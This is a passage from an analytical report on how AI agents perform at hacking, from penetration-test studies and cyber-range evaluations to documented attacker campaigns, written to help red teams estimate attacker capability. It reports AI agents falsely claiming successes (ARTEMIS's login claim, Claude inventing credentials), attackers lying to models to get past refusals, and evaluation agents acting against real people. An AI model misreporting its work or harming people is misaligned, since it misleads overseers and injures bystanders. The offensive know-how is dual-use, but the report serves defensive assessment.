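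The researchers chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, to test whether the agent couldn't exploit them or hadn't noticed them. They ran the GPT-5 version again with five levels of hints, from a detailed description down to the name of the machine, and allowed up to two hours for each. It found each weakness at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent struggles mainly to recognise promising patterns, rather than to carry out attacks. They made only one attempt at each level, so the results don't reliably show how much each level of hint helps. But they suggest that an expert, whether a tester or an attacker, could get much more out of an agent by pointing it at the right machine than it managed alone.

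ARTEMIS's other weakness was false alarms. Of the 22 findings its two versions submitted, seven were invalid or duplicates, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server answered "OK", but the server had only sent it back to the login page. A client's staff must spend time on such mistakes, whereas an attacker only makes a failed attempt that creates some extra activity defenders might notice.

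### How much the result says about an AI developer

By this report's definitions, this was a penetration test, not a red-team exercise. Participants looked for as many weaknesses as they could find and did not have to reach a particular file or stay hidden. The IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Participants were not allowed to deceive staff. It is unknown whether ARTEMIS would have kept operating for a day against defenders who were trying to stop it, and eight sub-agents probing at once might be easy to spot.

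With only ten people and one run of each agent, the researchers also could not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and ARTEMIS might have ranked several places higher or lower against another ten professionals. The winner had also studied the network from outside before receiving the machine for the test. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks. A longer test might have favoured the people, who were better at following a lead.

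According to an appendix, the researchers examined how one of the top professionals had worked on this network before designing a second version of their harness. The agent's instructions contained no list of weaknesses, but its working methods may have suited this network better than they would suit another. OpenAI helped fund the work with an unrestricted gift, and Gray Swan, where some of the researchers work, sells protection against the risks the paper describes.

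On the other hand, the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 and are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with current models, though the code is public. The study is best read as a lower bound on how well agents find ordinary weaknesses when nobody interferes. It provides little evidence about how they would perform against a well-guarded developer, which should have changed its factory passwords and have somebody watching for intruders.

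### XBOW's record on live websites

Commercial agents have worked on far more live systems, but most of the figures come from the companies that sell them. The main example is XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests of web applications. In 2025 it entered its agent in the rankings on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for a reward. The agent had no inside information about its targets. By June it led the platform's US ranking, and XBOW (2025) reports that it reached first place worldwide in August.

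XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives a total of nearly 1,060 submissions and breaks down what had become of them by June.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| The company fixed the flaw | 130 |
| The company accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | 303 |
| Somebody else had already reported it | 208 |
| "Informative": noted, without being treated as a flaw to fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
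| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The post also says that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but these figures contradict that. Of the 886 reports with a decision, the companies had accepted 433, or 49 per cent. Duplicates are usually real flaws too, and counting them brings the share to 72 per cent. XBOW explains that many of the other 28 per cent concerned types of flaw that a company's rules exclude, so those reports were not necessarily wrong. Even so, the results do not match the "zero false positives" that Ziegler (2026) claims for the company's method in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a different count, 285 vulnerabilities.

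Ziegler, who works at XBOW, also writes that there was no human in the loop. People took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws, but they helped interpret the companies' rules beforehand, and XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The acceptance rate therefore reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agent's.

XBOW checks its findings more strictly than ARTEMIS does. It runs thousands of short-lived agents, each with one narrow objective, and wherever possible a fixed program rather than a language model decides whether an agent succeeded. For example, if an agent reports that it can plant a script in a web page, an automated browser visits the page to see whether the script runs. This works well for web flaws with a clear sign of success, but it would be harder to write such a check for an account that has more access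 than it should.

A ranking on HackerOne rewards the total number of valid reports across many companies, and XBOW scored possible targets so that its agent could focus on the most promising. Criminals who will take any victim can work the same way. A group that wants one developer's weights cannot switch to an easier company, so the ranking is weak evidence of its chances. In the same campaign, XBOW also found a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto Networks' remote-access software that affected more than 2,000 machines. This discovery is more relevant to a developer, which may not know that software it relies on has such a flaw. A scanner that looks for known flaws would not find it.

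Ziegler describes a harder case, in which the agent used a 48-step chain to turn a minor flaw into the ability to read a server's files. This is some evidence against the complaint that agents cannot build one step on another. But Ziegler concedes that XBOW works within agreed limits and does not carry out whole attacks, which would include moving through a network, keeping access and stealing data.

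### The 28-minute comparison

XBOW's most quoted result dates from 2024, when the company had testing firms write 104 new web challenges and hired five professionals, from junior to principal, to solve as many as they could in 40 hours. XBOW reports that its agent solved 85 per cent in 28 minutes. The principal tester also solved 85 per cent and did better than the agent on the hardest challenges. The next-best person solved 59 per cent.

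The ratio of 40 hours to 28 minutes, about 86, does not measure the effort saved, because 40 hours was the time allowed and the company does not report how long the principal tester needed for the challenges that both solved. The test used challenges rather than a client's systems, although Ziegler's later phrase "40-hour manual assessment" might suggest otherwise. Every challenge had a hidden token to capture, so the agent could assume there was something to find and could confirm when it had found it.

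*We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, from the competitor Cobalt, has since reported solving 103 of the same 104 challenges. It says the score doesn't matter because such challenges reward only a small part of what a tester does for a client. Cobalt has its own reasons to say so, since it sells human testing as well as automated testing, but vendors rarely play down their own best results.

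There is little evidence from outside the companies. The security consultancy Doyensec compared XBOW with a rival product from Aikido, which paid for the work. Both ran on two open-source applications at the same $4,000 price, and a senior researcher checked each finding by hand. Aikido reports 49 verified vulnerabilities for its own product and 31 for XBOW's. Aikido's product had an advantage because it could read the source code, while XBOW's worked from outside. The two had only three findings in common, so a clean result from either would have been a poor guide to what an attacker using the other might find. Doyensec states in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* that the comparison was not meant to measure either product against human testers.

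Users are sceptical of AI testing tools. In a survey reported in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026), more than three-quarters said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. The survey records experience and opinion, and human testers miss critical flaws too, as the Stanford results show. A customer could settle how the two compare by hiring an agent and a human team to test the same systems and publishing both reports, but no such reports have come to light.

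### Testers with and without AI

None of these results measures the effort multiplier. To measure it, researchers would give professional testers the same live systems, let a random half of them use AI, and compare how long each half took to find the same things. We found no published trial of this kind. The Stanford study is not a substitute, because its agents worked without human partners. It also neither gave the professionals AI assistants nor forbade their use, so some may have used one.

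The nearest substitute for a study of experts working with agents is the randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues. On the easiest of its three attack chains, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technically trained participants.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives fuller figures for the company's November 2025 contest between teams with and without AI agents. All teams had 72 hours to attempt the same 36 challenges. AI-assisted teams solved 27 per cent of the challenges on average and the others 16 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. The report's headline figure is 3.2 because it averages the ratios for the individual challenges. If 5 per cent of AI-assisted teams and 1 per cent of the others solve a challenge, it counts as a fivefold advantage, even if very few teams solved it.

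The advantage also varies by task. It was 1.7 in forensics and 5.2 in secure coding, and it was largest on challenges of medium difficulty and smaller on hard ones. Among elite teams, the top 5 per cent, the fourfold advantage was in speed. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. If the top 5 per cent is counted separately within each group, six AI teams qualify as "elite".

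Separating the AI's contribution from the skill of its users is getting harder. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 contest had agents. The typical solution arrived 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, but the challenges, the entrants and their tools had also changed. If nearly every strong team uses AI, researchers will soon struggle to recruit experts who are used to working without it.

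Comparing an older model with a newer one avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which the research organisation METR asked every participant to speed up the same model-training program, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had nothing to do with security, so the figure may not carry over to security work.

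The design would suit red teams well, however. The condition from the worked example, *H*ₜ*M*ₜ ≥ *H*ₐ*M*ₐ, can also be written as

*H*ₜ / *H*ₐ ≥ *M*ₐ / *M*ₜ.

The quantity on the right is the attackers' multiplier divided by the testers'. A trial of two models measures this ratio directly, without anyone having to work unaided. If the ratio were 1.8 for security work, testers limited to the older model would need 1.8 times the attackers' hours to find the same paths. Such a trial needs a network that stays the same for every tester, but a live network changes once its owner starts fixing things. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of real environments that researchers can run repeatedly.

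## What do simulated attacks show about the newest models?

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks, and it stays the same for every model. AISI has built several ranges of increasing difficulty. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one in every completed run.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so the exercise resembles an assumed breach with a small head start. The agent has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine, then subvert the system that builds and releases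 the company's software, and finally copy out data. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so a model that completes 16 steps has done less than half the work.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports 3 completions in 10 attempts and an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also managed 3 in 10. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

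The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, lag behind the most capable models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that another Chinese model,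 Moonshot's Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. On average, it reached step 17, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The one completion may have been lucky, but an attacker who controls the model can keep trying. Kimi K3 completed the range only three months after the first model to do so, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

### A range without a planted route

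The designers of The Last Ones built in a path for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

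| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
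| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, which is 2.8 times as long and 2.6 times as much money. Both models attacked the same unchanged network, so this is close to the comparison proposed in the previous section. A red team limited to GPT-6 Astra might therefore need well over twice the budget of an attacker with GPT-6.2 Astra to get as far. These ratios are only a rough guide, because no people worked alongside the models and running time depends partly on how fast the maker's computers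 produce text.

Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. An adversary emulation that copies a group's known methods would not include tools that an agent invents during the attack.

The task was easier than a real intrusion. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. They are more relevant to someone who has stolen the weights and runs the model without its maker's controls.

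Results are more mixed in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

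These findings are compatible with Zero Energy. An attacker needs only one of the many possible routes through a company network, whereas a single hardened product may have no flaw that the model can exploit. If that is the explanation, a developer should expect an intruder with a current model to move through its general office network, and should rely more on a few well-isolated systems to hold the weights.

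Irregular's results also support the earlier point that different things are hard for AI than for people. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI estimates the pace of progress from a separate set of short, self-contained tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, which is how long experts need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

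In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows over *m* months by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*).

A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 2.8-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow by about 40 per cent during the ten-week engagement described in the first section.

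Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI notes that METR's measurements of software tasks imply a similar figure, 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The tasks are now too easy to settle the question. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

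A red team also cannot use the growth in a model's time horizon as a value for either side's effort multiplier. The horizon measures which tasks a model can finish, not how long the model takes or how much time it would save a skilled person.

### Why one model gives several results

The two Mythos Preview results came from different versions with the same name. The newer version also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so if a partner reported using "Mythos Preview", its readers would not know which version it meant. The rise from 3 to 6 completions in 10 attempts could be due to chance, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it is more capable.

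The token budget has a more regular effect. AISI plots the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones against the number of tokens used. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps, so

steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *a* and *b* differ between models. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps after 10 million tokens and about 16 after 100 million, so its *b* is about 6. Doubling the budget therefore adds 6 × log₁₀ 2, or nearly two steps. The operator needs no extra skill to get them.

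A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. Testers who stop at 10 million tokens save perhaps $75 per run but miss about six steps of the attack, possibly the ones that connect an ordinary machine to the valuable data. The gains from more tokens must eventually end, since the simulated attack has only 32 steps, but AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early, so a token limit that made little difference to a test in 2024 can make testers miss much of what a current model can do.

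The third influence is the harness, as GPT-5's results at Stanford showed. Because results vary by harness, Irregular tries several, and its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the success rate of the best one. That suits a developer who wants to know the worst a capable attacker could do, but it overstates what a tester with one ordinary harness would achieve. In late 2025 the best models' success rate on Irregular's hard private challenges rose from near zero to about 60 per cent within months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes the rise to both better harnesses and better models.

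### The Cyber Weapon Index

The US government contractor Booz Allen goes further and argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". It wants to assess the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together. For Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a realistic company network without human help, and gave each a score on its Cyber Weapon Index:

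CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing their source code. In an easy version, the model looks for planted flaws in a small piece of code, and in a difficult version it must find new flaws in a large one. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to control of the network. Each model tries this with and without credentials, so the score covers an assumed breach as well as an attack from outside. Booz Allen awards points for what it can confirm in the network's logs, which guards against false claims of success like the one ARTEMIS made about a default password.

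Claude Mythos ranked first, with 74 for research and 86 for intrusion, giving it a CWI of 80. Booz Allen credits only this model with carrying out the full chain, although four models gained full control of the network's domain, the system that manages its accounts and machines. Another four moved between machines, and 17 of the 18 models got into the network. A later edition adds newer models and replaces some of the original rankings.

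The index is a weak guide to a particular company's risk because it averages two abilities, research and intrusion. A model that scores 100 for research and 0 for intrusion gets the same 50 as one that scores 50 on both. The first could threaten a company that patches every known flaw, while the second is more dangerous to one with poor password practices and few barriers between networks. A developer would learn more from the two scores separately. Booz Allen also sells cyber services to the US government, and the report urges the government to expand its offensive and defensive AI.

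### Nineteen models against 300 servers

The model matters a great deal even when the harness stays the same. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes an academic paper of 11 June 2026 in which 19 open-weight and proprietary models used the same general-purpose harness and common security tools. The models had no prior information about the 300 target servers. Each easier server ran one vulnerable service and one secure service, and each harder server ran one vulnerable service and three secure ones. The agent had to work out which service was vulnerable before it could attack.

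Success rates differed more than sixfold between models, from 10.7 per cent (32 of the 300 servers) to 69.3 per cent (208 servers). In CAIBench, another set of security tests that Tech Times cites, results varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the combination of model and harness. Models that scored about 70 per cent on CAIBench's questions about security knowledge scored only 20 to 40 per cent in its multi-step exercises, so a model's ability to answer questions about hacking is a poor guide for choosing a testing tool.

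The 300-server study measures whether an agent can break into one small target. It does not test whether the agent can move through a network, avoid detection or steal anything. The study is most relevant to the volume gap, because a company with thousands of machines may have some that resemble the study's servers, and even the weakest model broke into about one in ten of those servers.

### What testers should record

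A client learns very little from a report that states only that the red team used AI. Suppose two teams using Opus 4.6 each report that they found no path to a developer's weights. The first ran a bare agent once and stopped it after 10 million tokens. The second ran an agent with sub-agents and a checking module ten times, with 100 million tokens per run. At AISI's prices, the first team spent about $8.50 on the model and the second about $850. Only the second result is much help in judging what an attacker willing to spend $1,000 could do.

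To show such a difference, testers need to record the exact model version, the harness and its tools, the token limit, the number of runs and the total cost. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were active, whether it refused any work, what internet access it had, and how much help people gave it. With these details, the client can compare the test with the attackers it expects and repeat the same test when a stronger model appears. The details are also necessary for estimating the testers' multiplier *M*ₜ.

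Internet access belongs on the list because evaluators are starting to restrict it. AISI used to give agents internet access so that they had the same tools as an attacker. In August 2026 it reported that some agents had used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most work around the beginning of October with tighter controls. The restrictions make the tests safer but less like a real attack, because an attacker's agent will not have them.

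### Missing defenders and saturated tests

AISI's published range results come from networks without active defenders. An agent on The Last Ones can set off any number of alarms without penalty, and the network has no defensive software. Irregular's results suggest that this matters. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most tasks, but on those that involve evading defences the two scored 52 and 51 per cent. The newer model may therefore have gained less against a developer with an alert security team than its range results suggest. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which would test this directly.

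On public tests, a model may also have seen the answers. *Big Enough to Break Out*, a September 2026 paper on penetration-testing agents, used three well-known practice machines. It warns that all three have published walkthroughs that may be in the models' training data, so solving one does not prove that the agent reasoned its way in. Private tests such as Irregular's reduce this problem, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Some future results may not be public. US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

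Tests also become too easy within months. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. In July, the most capable models achieved the most serious result on about 20 of its 41 flaws. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), the co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin said the company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Once two models both score 100 per cent, their scores cannot show which would be more useful to an attacker, though time and cost still can, as they did for the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

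High scores have not yet led to a matching rise in real attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but that nobody had observed a comparable increase in cyberattacks by late September. AISI later published the Zero Energy results, which led the NCSC to call for a response in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

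## What AI assistance do real attackers have?

The range results show what an attacker could do with a current model, but they matter for a test only if the attackers a developer worries about use such models. Public evidence comes from three groups, each of which sees only part of an attack. Model makers can read their own customers' requests, but can't see what an attacker does after switching to another company's model. Incident responders see what an intruder did in a victim's network, but often have to guess whether a person or an agent typed the commands. Researchers occasionally find logs on a server that an attacker left open. Careful attackers who run their own models are likely to be missing from all three sources.

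### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic has described the campaign that received its maximum risk score more fully than any other. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

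The attackers built a harness around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small jobs for sub-agents. The agents mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and had to approve the first exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The attackers lied to the model about the purpose of the work. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source testing software.

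Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. Taken literally, these shares imply an effort multiplier of 5 to 10, meaning that each hour of human work produced five to ten hours' worth of results. The true multiplier was probably lower. Anthropic based the shares on request volumes and patterns of activity, which do not show how long an expert would have needed to do the same work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results.

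Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could look for in their own logs.

### Five operations from the following year

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attacker | What AI did | What people did | What succeeded |
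|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group, which Anthropic connects with the state group Midnight Blizzard | Ran deceptive-message campaigns and commands in victims' networks; rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Chose each target and refined the workflows | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from another |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Searched for exposed credentials, explored victims' systems and copied data | Set general goals and extorted victims | Theft of data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider |
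| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, including two undergraduates | Looked for new flaws in security products around the clock; mapped possible targets | Built the workflows and took part in intrusions | Theft of student data; access to a retailer's live systems |
| One French-speaking political activist | Examined targets, reviewed code and helped write attack tools | Chose targets and published stolen data | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
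| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked web applications without supervision | Set the scope for each target | Theft of an AI vendor's credentials for several model makers' services |

The last case is the most relevant to AI developers. The attacker had previously targeted hotel-booking and financial platforms. After breaking into the AI vendor, the attacker tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. Access to a model is less valuable than its weights, but the case shows that one criminal can repeat an attack path across many AI companies within a week. In a separate case, SiliconANGLE reports that a group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

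In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Staff who need six hours to respond, as in the earlier example, would have been too late to stop the attacker.

All five operations used Claude models less capable than Anthropic's best. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that those models' safeguards kept attackers away or that the company missed some attackers.

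This time Anthropic published internet addresses and other indicators for several of the groups. It also notes that Microsoft had described the Russian group's attacks through hotel wifi in July 2026. There is therefore some outside evidence for the attacks, but the account of what AI contributed still comes from Anthropic alone. OpenAI's latest threat reports, *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, deal with covert influence campaigns rather than intrusions. As a result, much of the detailed public evidence about AI-assisted intrusions concerns a single company's models.

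### Suspected Chinese operations reported in August 2026

The Israeli company Dream Security described a four-day attack on Taiwan's government in early July, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* summarises its findings. Starting from one government portal, AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The attackers had combined two free AI agent projects into a harness that ran up to eight sub-agents at once. Tenable, which sells security products, calls the attack "near-autonomous". People chose the targets and set the objectives.

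Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the ministry described a mixture of manual work and agent-assisted attacks from overseas, and did not mention China. Dream's more detailed claims are harder to check because, as TechRadar points out, it published no indicators and did not identify the model. Dream's summary also says that the attackers installed backdoors, while its step-by-step account says that authentication blocked one. The ministry's statement is good evidence that agents took part, but the claims about their degree of autonomy and the suspected link to China rest on Dream's analysis.

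Researchers at the security company Hunt found an open directory containing attackers' scripts and logs, along with victims' source code. Based on these files, Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a China-linked campaign had built Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek-v4-pro into its attack process. Investigators can learn from such logs which model an attacker used, which they usually cannot determine from a victim's network.

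In a third case, AI helped a Chinese espionage group expand its malware. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on seven families of the group's remote-access tools. Uren expects such use of AI to make it much harder to attribute attacks by grouping similar behaviour. It would also make adversary emulation harder, because a group's methods must stay recognisable for long enough to copy.

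Another exposed workspace suggests a smaller role for AI. In late July, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a lone Chinese-speaking operator who used an agent with a DeepSeek model to search for vulnerable machines. But according to Tenable, the operator's confirmed successes, including data theft from three targets, came from manual exploitation.

### Where attackers get their models

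Most of the documented attackers used commercial models. Some opened accounts under false pretences, while others stole paying customers' access keys or bought stolen keys from brokers. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key makes the attacker's activity look like the owner's and provides free computing power, so RAND's budget figures are a poor guide to how much AI an attacker can use. Techzine reports that the average price of an AI account on the illicit market doubled in 2026, and that one reselling operation offered access at 40 to 60 per cent below retail price.

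Attackers can also use open-weight models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects an alleged China-linked group, UNC6508, of running such models inside victims' cloud systems, where no model maker can see the prompts. These models are less capable than the best closed ones. If they lag by 4 to 7 months and time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, the best closed model's time horizon would be about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model's (2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)).

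Scale AI's November 2026 comparison of refusals on 1,849 prompts does not change that estimate. An attacker needs a model that both complies with requests and has the skill to carry them out, and the comparison measures only compliance.

There is less evidence of attackers building their own models. Criminals advertise "independent" hacking models, but Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 found that one, Xanthorox, relied on commercial models. None of the intrusions described above involved a model that a state had trained for itself. But a state could keep such a model secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

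Attackers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Techzine reports that some campaigns to extract the abilities of Google's models used more than 100 million prompts. The only misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in Anthropic's September report was a distillation case. Distillation could shorten the open-weight lag, although public accounts do not show how much hacking skill it transfers.

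A good harness is no longer scarce either. Anthropic found that freely available attack frameworks reproduce much of what the Chinese group built for itself in 2025. Tenable found that three unrelated attackers had similar capabilities, which it attributes to the free tools they all used.

### Stolen passwords, deception and the Binance theft

Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its clients, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases also relied on familiar methods, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and deceptive messages. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

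This evidence counts against the idea that attackers have moved on to new techniques. It is much weaker evidence about the volume and speed of attacks, because AI can help an attacker steal passwords too. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for credentials. ITPro describes an attacker who, in under six hours, used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials. An investigator could correctly record "stolen password" as the cause of a later break-in without noticing that AI had made the theft easier.

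AI is also helping attackers find new flaws, even if they exploit them in familiar ways. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes criminal attack code for a previously unknown flaw, the first such code that Google believes AI helped develop. The Changsha group found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, though Anthropic does not say how many proved usable.

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, one of the largest thefts on record. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism reported that, according to Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, used sham job interviews, and hijacked one of the company's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that only the hijacking of the tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the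 theft is poor evidence that attackers need AI of their own.

Mandiant had already investigated a case in which a credential-stealing program hijacked an AI tool on the victim's machine to find access tokens. Attackers could use an AI developer's internal assistants the same way, and a red team that isn't allowed to test those assistants will miss this route.

People remain involved in even the most automated attacks. The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports that by September Google had not seen a fully automated campaign. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Human involvement is declining, but attackers still have good reasons to choose their own targets and decide what to do with stolen data.

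### What a tester can assume

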